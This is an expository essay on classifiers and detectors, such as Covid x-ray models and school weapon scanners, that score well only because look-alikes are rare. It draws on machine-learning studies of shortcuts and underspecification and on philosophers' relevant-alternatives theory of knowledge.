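# Classifiers that are right only because look-alikes are rare: how to find, measure and judge the weakness

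## What it means to be right only because look-alikes are rare

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers usually build one with machine learning. They collect examples, label each with its category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. Many classifiers answer only yes or no. One might search chest scans for signs of a disease, and another might search camera footage for guns. Engineers call these programs detectors, and they raise an alarm when the answer is yes.

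A detector's target is the kind of thing it is meant to find. Most of its inputs are not targets and look nothing like one. A few are look-alikes, which are not targets but resemble one closely enough that the detector may accept them. Researchers also call look-alikes distractors, confusers, mimics or hard negatives, where a "negative" is anything that is not a target.

A detector can mistake nearly every look-alike for a target and still get an excellent test score if the test contains very few look-alikes. The score then depends partly on the program and partly on where it was tested. Where look-alikes are common, most of the detector's alarms may be false, even though the program is unchanged and finds targets as well as before.

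Describing this weakness takes four measures. The acceptance rate is the share of a given kind of thing that the detector labels as target, so a detector has separate acceptance rates for targets, each sort of look-alike, and everything else. The acceptance rate for targets is called the hit rate, or recall. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct. Accuracy is the fraction of all answers that are correct, including those where the detector correctly raises no alarm. The hit rate concerns only targets, so it stays the same whatever else passes the camera, while precision and accuracy depend on the mix of targets, look-alikes and everything else.

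The training environment is the mix of things from which the training and test data came, and the deployment environment is the mix the classifier is used on. The look-alike share of an environment is the fraction of its items that are look-alikes. A distribution shift is any difference between the two environments. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the usual formal version, which is that P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y), where x is the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and y is its correct label. This means that the two environments differ in how often each combination of features and label occurs. Such shifts are hard to avoid. Groh reports that when researchers rebuilt two standard image tests by closely following the original collection procedures, the scores of dozens of existing models fell by 3% to 15%. The shift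 that matters most here is a rise in the look-alike share.

### One detector in two hospitals

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a detector that reliably separates Covid patients from healthy ones but also labels patients with SARS as having Covid. SARS is a lung disease caused by a related coronavirus and has not circulated since 2004. The detector works well in a hospital with very few SARS cases but badly in one where SARS is fairly common. Vandenburgh uses the case to argue about when a detector's users can know that its answer is correct, but it is also a good arithmetical example.

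The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the detector, called Rule 1, accepts 95% of images from Covid patients, 90% of images from SARS patients and 1% of images from everyone else. Two hospitals each scan 10,000 patients, one image per patient, and 500 of the patients at each hospital have Covid. Hospital A has 10 SARS patients, a look-alike share of 0.1%, and Hospital B has 1,000, a share of 10%.

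| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covid: patients / alarms | 500 / 475 | 500 / 475 |
| SARS: patients / alarms | 10 / 9 | 1,000 / 900 |
| All others: patients / alarms | 9,490 / 95 | 8,500 / 85 |
| True alarms | 475 | 475 |
| False alarms | 104 | 985 |
| Precision | 82% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 89.9% |

A doctor who acts on an alarm is right about four times in five at Hospital A, but one time in three at Hospital B. Rule 1 is the same program in both places, with the same three acceptance rates, and it finds 475 of the 500 Covid patients in each.

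Suppose the hospital's engineers tested Rule 1 only at Hospital A, and compared it with a better rule that rejected every SARS image and otherwise behaved identically. The better rule would avoid nine false alarms in 10,000 scans. Its accuracy would be 98.8% against Rule 1's 98.7%, a difference few people would investigate. At Hospital B the same improvement would remove 900 false alarms and raise accuracy from 89.9% to 98.9%. Rule 1's score at Hospital A therefore correctly measures its accuracy there but provides almost no evidence about how it handles SARS.

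Rule 1 rejects 99% of patients who have neither Covid nor SARS, but it can't tell the two diseases apart. This causes few errors at Hospital A because SARS is rare among its patients, and that is the sense in which a detector can be right only because look-alikes are rare.

### Two kinds of look-alike

Rule 1 could accept SARS images either because the image does not contain the difference or because the program does not use it. If two infections damage the lung in the same way, neither a program nor a radiologist can tell them apart from that scan alone, so they need other information, such as a laboratory test. The second problem can arise in the programs Vandenburgh discusses, which identify gulls partly by the water behind them. Such a program may label a warbler in front of water as a gull, although a birdwatcher would see the mistake at once from the same photograph.

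The two cases differ in whether a shift changes the correct answer. If the image contains the difference, moving from Hospital A to Hospital B changes how often each image appears but not its correct label. In Groh's list of shifts, this is a covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of a label given the image, does not. If Covid and SARS produce interchangeable images, the probability of the label changes too. Among Covid and SARS patients, an image showing the shared pattern comes from a Covid patient 500 times out of 510 at Hospital A and 500 times out of 1,500 at Hospital B. Even a perfect reader of images should therefore answer "Covid" at Hospital A and "probably not Covid" at Hospital B. More training on the images alone cannot produce a fixed rule that gets both right.

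Real SARS images seem to fall between the two kinds. *Covid-19 imaging*, a narrative review, describes the features of Covid on chest CT as non-specific and similar to those of SARS and MERS, a third coronavirus disease. *CT imaging changes of corona virus disease 2019(COVID-19)*, a study from several hospitals in southwest China, calls the resemblance marked but notes that SARS often begins as a single lesion in one lung. According to *COVID-19 variant radiological findings with high lightening other coronavirus family*, Covid is more likely to show in both lungs on the first image, but most SARS cases later spread to several sites, and in 75% of patients to both lungs. An early image may therefore contain a clue for telling the two diseases apart that is missing from a later one. A disease need not belong wholly to one kind, because only some of its images may be separable.

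The same uncertainty arises with gun detection. In October 2025 a camera system made by Omnilert raised an alarm over a student at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, who had been holding a bag of crisps. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. That suggests people could tell the look-alike from a gun and the program could not. But an Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*) that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's staff had verified it before passing it on. It is also disputed what the look-alike was, since The Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alarm to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag.

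Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a false alarm at a middle school that human review apparently also failed to catch. Analysts at the company ZeroEyes check each image before they notify a school. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like one.

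When a program mistakes a clarinet for a rifle, we should compare it with a person who sees the same frame, at the same resolution, with the same hand half covering the object. A person who sees both objects lying on a table has a much easier task. If careful people also fail on the frame, the fault lies at least partly with the camera or its placement.

### Missed targets, altered images and rare targets

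Accepting look-alikes is only one way a detector can go wrong, and people often discuss it together with other errors that need different remedies.

A detector may miss a target that is present, but Rule 1's weakness does not affect the hit rate. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a schoolmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where an Omnilert system was running. The system raised no alarm because the gun never came into view of the cameras running the software, as the company confirmed to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Misses and false alarms are linked in practice, because most detectors have a sensitivity setting, and turning it up catches more targets but also causes more false alarms. The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, described such a case in its complaint against Evolv, a maker of walk-through weapon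 scanners. A scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%.

Deliberately altered images differ from ordinary look-alikes because somebody has to design them. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image, chosen to exploit a particular program, can flip its answer. Groh mentions a small sticker on a stop sign, and Vandenburgh a method that changes a single pixel. The SARS patients at Hospital B, by contrast, arrive with ordinary, unaltered scans. Vandenburgh adds that the possibility of an attack on the detector matters less than how likely one is where the detector operates. Where attackers are common, their images become part of the deployment mix, and the difference from ordinary look-alikes shrinks.

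Rarity of targets is the easiest of the three to confuse with the weakness, because it also lowers precision. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect on financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They used a program that scanned share-index futures for sudden price moves to detect official economic announcements, and they checked its detections against the official record. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections was false. On first Fridays, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a broad set of business days, where about 10% of candidates were real, 81.7% of detections were false. A calculation that assumed the program always accepted about 36% of non-targets came within 3.3% of the measured precision in all three cases.

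Rule 1's precision would also fall if Covid became scarce. If Hospital A had 50 Covid patients instead of 500, and 450 more patients with neither disease, Rule 1 would raise about 48 true alarms and 108 false ones. Its precision would be roughly 30%, slightly worse than at Hospital B. But it would still accept 1.1% of all patients without Covid, so anyone who had measured that rate could have predicted the drop. At Hospital B the rate is 10.4%, and a team that assumed the 1.1% from Hospital A would expect a precision of 82% there and get 33%. The rate is an average over the mix of non-targets, so it changes when look-alikes become more common but holds steady when only the targets become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026) shows the effect of the mix separately. With attacks at 2% of cases throughout, one detector's precision was 0.117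 when all the non-attacks were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives.

Rare targets can also make a classifier's accuracy misleadingly high. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that hardly ever reports it will be right nearly all the time, whether or not its answers have anything to do with the disease. A program that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate at either of the invented hospitals, and at Hospital B it would be more accurate than Rule 1.

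In actual use the two conditions often occur together. Baltimore City has Evolv weapons scanners at 27 high schools, and CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that school leaders presented to a city committee. About 14,000 students come in each morning and roughly 30% of entries set off an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and, up to the hearing, one BB gun in the current one. With so few weapons to find, even a very good scanner would have had precision close to zero. The 4,200 daily alerts, however, occur because students carry laptops and drinks to school.

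## Why training leaves look-alikes accepted

Training adjusts the program to minimize its average error on the labelled examples. Each example counts once in the average, so each kind of example influences the program roughly in proportion to its share of the total. At Hospital A, only 10 images in 10,000 come from SARS patients.

A detector's error rate is

E = t(1 − h) + s·a + r·b

where t, s and r are the shares of targets, look-alikes and everything else, h is the hit rate, and a and b are the acceptance rates for look-alikes and for everything else. For Rule 1 at Hospital A this gives 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.949 × 0.01, or about 0.0129, which is 129 errors in 10,000 scans.

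The look-alike term, s·a, can never exceed s, so at a look-alike share of 0.1%, rejecting every look-alike raises accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Rule 1 would gain slightly more by lowering its acceptance rate for ordinary patients from 1% to 0.9% than by rejecting every SARS image. Either improvement would be hard to detect in a test of 10,000 patients, because it would remove only about 10 errors, and Rule 1's error count would typically vary by about 11 between random samples of that size.

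Most training procedures minimise a loss that penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, rather than a plain count of errors. Ten SARS images on which the program is confidently wrong can therefore make up a larger share of the loss than of the training images. But the loss is still an average over the training mix, so a thousand such images in a mix of the same size would carry a hundred times as much weight.

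### When the fragile rule scores better

Suppose the engineers could also have built Rule 2, which requires a further sign that SARS patients seldom show, and so accepts only 9% of SARS images. Some Covid patients also lack this sign, so Rule 2 accepts 90% of Covid images, while Rule 1 accepts 95%. Both rules accept 1% of images from everyone else. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Errors in 10,000 scans | Rule 1, Hospital A | Rule 2, Hospital A | Rule 1, Hospital B | Rule 2, Hospital B |
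|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid patients missed | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| SARS patients accepted | 9 | 1 | 900 | 90 |
| Others accepted | 95 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 129 | 146 | 1,010 | 225 |

A procedure that minimises errors will select Rule 1 at Hospital A and Rule 2 at Hospital B. The procedure works correctly at Hospital A, because Rule 1 is more accurate there and finds 25 Covid patients whom Rule 2 would miss.

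Rule 2 becomes the more accurate one when the SARS images it rejects outnumber the Covid patients it gives up. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two rules' acceptance rates for SARS, and h₁ and h₂ for their hit rates. Rule 2 then wins if

s(a₁ − a₂) > t(h₁ − h₂)

If 5% of patients have Covid, the right-hand side is 0.0025, and Rule 2 does better once s exceeds 0.31%, or about 31 SARS patients in 10,000. Below that point, more scans with the same mix of patients would only make the choice of Rule 1 more certain.

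D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a structural failure, in which a program with the right features cannot get the best score on the training mix. Their example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps sometimes using information that was not in the photograph, so a program that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In use, the program would see the lesion before any doctor had marked it.

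### When several rules tie

If Hospital A had no SARS patients, s would be zero, and a rule that accepted every SARS image would score exactly as well as an otherwise identical rule that accepted none. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different programs that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the training environment that the engineers set aside for testing. If the pipeline responds only to that score, the program it returns depends on something arbitrary, perhaps the random seed, which is the number that determines the program's starting values and the order of the training examples.

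The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the epidemics they describe later diverge. In their simulation, two such fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Similarly, training on a hospital's scans can determine how a detector classifies Covid and healthy lungs without determining how it classifies SARS.

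The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard neural network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% correct on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the pixelated images, so choosing the run with the top test score would not have helped.

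The networks also disagreed with one another more often on unfamiliar images. Two of them disagreed on 16% of ImageNet test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in varied settings and positions. Part of that increase is expected, because the networks got only 26% of ObjectNet right and can choose different wrong labels for the same image, so the pixelated images are cleaner evidence.

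Medical programs showed a similar but weaker pattern. Ten versions of a program for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type that was missing from the training set than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also compared a skin-condition classifier's accuracy across skin types. Only one type showed variation that was hard to explain by small samples, and they describe that result as exploratory.

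These experiments used damaged images, odd viewpoints and new cameras, not look-alikes. They show that programs with the same test score can behave differently on things the test does not contain, but they don't measure how often a program will accept things that resemble its target.

It's useful to know whether a failure comes from a tie or from a fragile rule that scores better. If the rules tie, retraining with a new seed may produce a program that rejects the look-alikes, and you can choose that program without lowering test accuracy. At Hospital A, Rule 1 scores slightly better than Rule 2, so each new run would tend towards Rule 1, and anyone who insisted on Rule 2 would have to accept the lower score.

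### Why the rule is often a simple one

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that when several rules fit the training data well enough, networks tend to learn whichever is easiest for them. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network used location, and when the researchers moved the stars and moons around, it did no better than guessing. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training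 pictures favoured shape over location. The researchers add that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used location. The outcome therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the pictures.

Ordinary training favours simple rules in two ways. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works, because confident correct answers leave little loss to remove. The usual method of adjusting the network's weights also tends to produce simple functions. Large collections of pictures don't necessarily correct this, since most of the cows in them stand on grass. A network may then recognise cows partly by the grass and fail on a cow at the beach. Another may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

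Training leaves look-alikes accepted in much the same way. Suppose hazy patches in both lungs separate Covid patients from nearly everybody else at Hospital A. Once the network responds to the patches, most of its loss is gone. Learning the finer difference between Covid patches and SARS patches would improve its results on only ten images, and that difference is probably harder to learn.

### Covid detectors that read the edges of the x-ray

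Early in the pandemic, researchers published many programs that seemed to detect Covid from chest x-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors in the same way to find out what such detectors relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

The Covid-negative training images came from a collection of 112,120 x-rays taken at one American hospital, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health. The Covid-positive images came from an online collection of 408 x-rays, gathered from the figures of scientific papers and from websites. Because the two classes had separate sources, anything that identified an image's source also gave the diagnosis.

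The detectors did very well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on x-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler programs did no better in Valencia. Some Valencian patients with positive laboratory tests might have had clear lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted an x-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid on it.

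They then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the program's answer. The maps sometimes marked the lungs. They often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which a radiologist normally checks for Covid.

For the second technique, DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to turn a Covid-negative x-ray into one that would pass for positive, and the reverse. These counterfactual images show how an x-ray would have to differ for the detector to give the opposite answer. The generators changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also often added or removed side letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the generators had evidently changed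 most of what the detectors used.

Finally, the researchers edited x-rays by hand. When they swapped the side letters between a positive and a negative image, the detector's odds of Covid for the negative image rose roughly a millionfold (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect in nearly all of 1,000 trials. Patients' shoulders tended to reach the top of the image in the Covid-positive collection, and moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners also raised the odds.

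A more carefully assembled training set didn't solve the problem. Detectors trained on the Valencian x-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team, did well on x-rays from that source and badly on the American and online images. The Valencian negatives still came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can overstate how well a detector works. If sick patients everywhere tend to have their x-rays taken in a particular position, a detector that uses position will pass the test. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of Covid. This is an inference, because nobody can say exactly how much of the half of the performance that remained when detectors were tested on the Valencian x-rays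 came from cues such as position.

Better collections can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs built to check whether image sharpness or contrast alone predicts the Covid label. Both did in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. A detector trained on those three collections might still accept SARS, because the programs tested only for these two shortcuts.

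### A background cue is a different fault from a look-alike

The shortcuts DeGrave and colleagues found are background cues, such as the letters marking left or right on an X-ray and the position of the shoulders, which are not part of Covid. A look-alike shares features of the target itself, as a SARS patient shares the hazy lungs of a Covid patient. Relying on shortcuts and accepting look-alikes are separate faults, and a detector can have either one without the other.

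If engineers cover everything in the image except the lungs, the side letters can no longer have any effect, but Rule 1 may still accept 90% of SARS images because the resemblance is inside the lungs. By contrast, a detector that relied on side letters might accept a healthy patient, whom no doctor would call a look-alike, just because the x-ray came from the wrong collection.

Engineers can separate the two faults by changing one thing at a time. They can test for reliance on a background cue by altering the side letters while keeping the same patient. To test whether the classifier accepts look-alikes, they can replace a Covid patient with a SARS patient while keeping the hospital, machine and position the same. Some errors involve both faults. When the gull detector that Vandenburgh discusses accepts a warbler, the bird somewhat resembles a gull, and the water behind it may also contribute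 to the error.

Reliance on background cues and acceptance of look-alikes can both arise from the same training, because in each case a cue worked well enough on the available examples. But data that vary the background won't necessarily contain look-alikes, and removing every background cue a team can find does not test whether the classifier accepts them.

### What a detector does with things it has never seen

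Training examples rarely cover everything a detector will meet, because engineers can collect a representative sample of guns but not of everything that isn't a gun. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives a formal account of the resulting danger. In its example, a program learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds by placing a flat boundary between them. The program then labels anything on the dogs' side a dog, even a raccoon that is far from every dog in the training set.

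They call the region far from all known examples open space, and define open-space risk as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_O} f(x) dx

Here x is the measured features of an input, and f(x) is 1 if the program accepts the input and 0 if it doesn't. O is the accepted part of open space, and S_O is a large ball that contains O and all the target examples. The fraction is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from anything known. If the program accepts a region of volume 10, and 8 of that is open space, its risk is 0.8. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, still uses this definition.

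Open-space risk explains why a detector may accept a raccoon, or something that resembles nothing in particular. It's a poor guide to look-alikes, for two reasons. First, it measures volume, and a large volume may receive no inputs while a small one receives a thousand a day. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out how common each class is. Second, if SARS images lie close to many Covid images, they aren't in open space, so a detector with an open-space risk of zero could still accept every SARS image.

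An idea known as the familiarity hypothesis fits these nearby cases better. A typical network has learned to respond to many visual patterns, or features. It scores an image for category k by adding up

Σ_j w_jk · z_j

where z_j is how strongly feature j is present and w_jk is how much that feature counts towards the category. According to the hypothesis, a network gives a low score to a new kind of object mainly because familiar features are missing, and not because it has noticed new ones. Measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, agree with this. In a network trained on six of the categories, an image from one of those six strongly activated about ten features on average, and an image from the other four only about six.

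If the hypothesis is right, a detector is likely to accept an object that has the target's features plus an extra one. A clarinet held at shoulder height may show the long dark barrel that counts towards "rifle". A person would recognise it by its keys and mouthpiece, but if no training example required the network to respond to them, they subtract little or nothing from the score. The CIFAR-10 measurements don't test this directly, because most of the new categories were not close look-alikes of the old ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) provides closer evidence. It reports that networks tend to confidently confuse new categories with very similar familiar ones, which it calls the "familiarity trap". High confidence also makes out-of-distribution detection harder, because unknown inputs need not produce uncertain outputs, as *Learning and the Unknown* points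 out.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a related experiment with images that look like nonsense to people but that networks label confidently. Volunteers who had to choose which label a computer would give did better than chance on most of the images. The psychologists who ran the experiment suggested that the networks had captured what things look like but could not distinguish that from what things are. Buckner thinks this is unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks to make the distinction. If everything in the training set that looks like a gun is a gun, "looks like a gun" and "is a gun" produce the same labels for every training image.

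### When training for accuracy finds the right features

Training for accuracy may sometimes lead a classifier to rely on the right features, as Vandenburgh allows despite being generally worried about the problem. The x-ray study gives this some support. Its generated images showed changes inside the lungs as well as at the borders, which DeGrave and colleagues took as a sign that networks can learn the genuine marks of Covid. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering a program towards suitable features need not lower its test score. When several programs tie on that score, one of them may already use the right features.

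A cue can also be sound even if it seems strange to people. Buckner describes experiments in which networks learned from images altered to fool other networks, then correctly classified new, ordinary photographs. The altered images must have contained patterns that help predict the label, although people can't see them. So a saliency map that marks an unexpected region is a reason to investigate a detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail elsewhere.

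The inequality for Rule 1 and Rule 2 suggests that training for accuracy will tend to find the features that separate Covid from SARS if ignoring them causes enough errors in the training set, provided that the images contain those features and the network can learn them. I would therefore trust a detector trained at Hospital B more than one trained at Hospital A, even if the Hospital A detector scored higher on its own hospital's data.

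Bigger models and more data help, though it is harder to say by how much. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. Its 30 versions scored 86.2% on ImageNet and did far better than ResNet-50 on damaged images. But on images with badly reduced contrast, their scores still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. BiT is now an old model, and its results may not apply to current ones. For chest x-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* relies on earlier work for its warning that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

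A large model may well have been trained on labelled clarinets, or even SARS scans, before anyone adapts it to a particular job, so it could have features that a smaller model lacks. But if engineers adapt it using only Hospital A's scans, those features will still prevent at most ten errors in 10,000. Recent detectors can have the weakness too. The 2026 precision figures for the detector of hijacked LLM agents imply that it accepted hard negatives about three times as often as ordinary ones.

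## Deciding which look-alikes a system must tell apart

A tester needs a rule for which look-alikes count, because no test can include everything that might pass for a target. To cover every possible imitation of Covid, a team would need scans of SARS, of diseases nobody has described yet, and of healthy lungs edited to look ill. Every detector would accept some of these, so they would all fail the test, and the results wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But a test on Hospital A's ordinary patients would contain too few look-alikes to reveal this weakness.

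Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what a person must be able to rule out to know something. We say that someone knows there is a robin on the lawn, even though they couldn't rule out a perfect mechanical robin. According to the relevant alternatives theory, a person knows something if they can rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, even if they can't rule out the others. The theory's supporters disagree about what makes an alternative relevant, but a tester can turn most of their suggestions into questions about a system.

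### Zebras and painted mules

In *Epistemic Operators*, Dretske (1970) imagines a father at the zoo who tells his son that the animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. Most of us would say he knows this. If they are zebras, they are not mules disguised as zebras. But the father has no good evidence that they aren't disguised mules. Disguised mules would have stripes too, and he hasn't examined the animals closely or asked the staff. He may think the trick is unlikely, but that is different from knowing it hasn't happened.

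Dretske, unlike a sceptic, thinks the father knows that the animals are zebras, even though he does not know that they are not disguised mules. For Dretske, knowing that something is an A means knowing that it is an A rather than a B, a C or a D, and disguised mules are not normally among the alternatives.

What counts as good evidence depends on the alternatives. In another of Dretske's examples, Lefty has killed Otto. Otto's dead body is a good reason to believe that Lefty killed him rather than injured him, but it's hardly a reason to believe that the killer was Lefty rather than George. Similarly, for a Covid detector, hazy patches in both lungs are good evidence that a patient has Covid rather than healthy lungs, but poor evidence that the patient has Covid rather than SARS. The claim that a detector recognises Covid is therefore incomplete until the tester specifies the alternatives.

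Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, accepts the theory but disagrees with Dretske about what the father knows. She argues that if he knows that the animal is a zebra, and that no zebra is a mule, then he also knows that it isn't a painted mule. In her view he needs no evidence for this, because a painted mule is not a relevant possibility in an ordinary zoo. To deny that he knows it, Dretske has to use a longer list of alternatives for "it isn't a painted mule" than for "it's a zebra", which Stine considers close to equivocation.

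A tester doesn't have to settle this, because on both views the father's eyesight doesn't exclude the mule. He relies on what he knows about zoos. Similarly, if a team leaves SARS out of a test because no patient has it, their reason comes from the hospital's records, not from the detector. They can say that the detector's Covid alarms are reliable at this hospital, but not that it distinguishes Covid from SARS. Stine's complaint about switching lists applies here too, since a team that tested against five look-alikes should not describe the result as if it had tested against ten.

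### Barns, twins and wolves

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) treats knowing as the ability to tell things apart, as in "he doesn't know right from left". In his best-known example, which philosophers call the fake barn case, Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. He has good eyesight and a clear view of it. But the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not heard of them, and he happens to have pointed out a real barn.

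Goldman expects us to say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and to withdraw the claim when we learn about the facades. Henry's evidence is the same whether or not the district has facades. Even without them, the object could conceivably have been a facade, but their presence makes this possibility relevant. At Hospital B, Rule 1 is in Henry's position. When it correctly labels a Covid patient, it responds to features that the SARS patients there also have.

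A tendency to make mistakes doesn't undermine every correct answer, however. In Goldman's example, Oscar sees a dachshund and correctly believes that it's a dog. Wolves visit the same field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. But he still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look to him like a German shepherd, not a dachshund. An alternative counts against a judgement only if it would lead to the same judgement and would look the same in every respect that influenced that judgement.

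A gun detector might mistake clarinets for rifles. That is a reason to doubt its rifle alarms, but not much reason to doubt its pistol alarms. So a tester should record which form of the target each look-alike resembles. A single acceptance rate for all gun look-alikes could make the pistol alarms seem less reliable than they are and the rifle alarms more reliable.

Goldman also describes Sam, who can't tell Judy from her twin, Trudy. Their eyebrows differ, but Sam has never learned to use eyebrows to recognise Judy. The twins' mother can tell them apart. Whether two things are look-alikes therefore depends on who is looking, and it can change with practice. People can propose look-alikes for a detector's list, but only testing the detector shows which of them it accepts, and the team has to test it again after each retraining.

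The same object can also be a look-alike from one position and not from another. Goldman specifies each alternative by the object, its properties, and its distance, orientation and surroundings (for example, 20 feet away, facing the observer, in moonlight). "Clarinet" is therefore too vague an entry for a test list. A more specific entry, such as "clarinet held at shoulder height, seen from the side in a dim corridor", gives a team something it could photograph.

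### Questions for a tester

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, says that a person knows a proposition if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for those we are properly ignoring. Evidence eliminates a possibility if the person's experience or memory would have been different had that possibility been true. If SARS and Covid can produce identical scans, such a scan alone does not eliminate SARS, so someone relying on it knows that the patient has Covid only if we are properly ignoring SARS. Lewis gives several rules for deciding which possibilities we may ignore, and a tester can adapt them.

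A tester should first ask whether the look-alike occurs where people will use the detector. Under Lewis's Rule of Actuality, we may never ignore what is actually the case, even if the person whose knowledge we are judging cannot discover it. If that person's circumstances differ from ours, we must go by theirs. By analogy, a look-alike that is present in the deployment environment counts even if the developers have never come across it. Lewis also allows us to presume that a sample is representative until we have reason to think otherwise. A team may therefore presume that last year's scans are representative, but must drop that presumption when the patients change.

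The Rule of Actuality covers only the case in front of the observer. Henry is looking at a real barn, so this rule does not explain why he fails to know that it is one. Lewis explains that with the Rule of Resemblance, under which a possibility is relevant if it strikingly resembles one that we may not ignore. The possibility that Henry is looking at a facade resembles his actual situation, in which facades are plentiful and real barns scarce. In the same way, the presence of SARS patients at Hospital B makes SARS relevant even to the scan of a patient who has Covid.

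Some look-alikes are absent but could easily turn up. Dretske defines a relevant alternative as one that might have been realised in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not been. If Brenda doesn't order dessert, she might have ordered one and eaten it, but she would not have thrown it at the waiter, or taken it home to a sick friend, because she has no sick friend. Dretske admits in a footnote that the definition isn't very illuminating, since everything depends on "might". Stine thinks that it includes too many alternatives. She counts an alternative as relevant only when we have some reason to believe that it is actually the case, not just that it could be.

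Stine's standard suits a visitor judging one animal, but a tester has to consider everything the detector will meet in months of use. If each new patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a certain disease, there is little reason to suspect it in any one of them, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 patients has it is about 63%. Her demand for a reason is still useful if the tester applies it to the whole period. Before a look-alike that isn't there now goes on the list, someone should be able to say how it would arrive. For example, a school that is about to start a band can expect clarinets.

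A look-alike can also belong on the list because it resembles one already there. Lewis uses his Rule of Resemblance to explain why you don't know that your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. One ticket will win and yours resembles it, so you can't ignore the possibility that yours is the winner. Similarly, if a school's list includes clarinets because students carry them to band practice, it should include flutes and oboes, even if no flute has ever set off an alarm.

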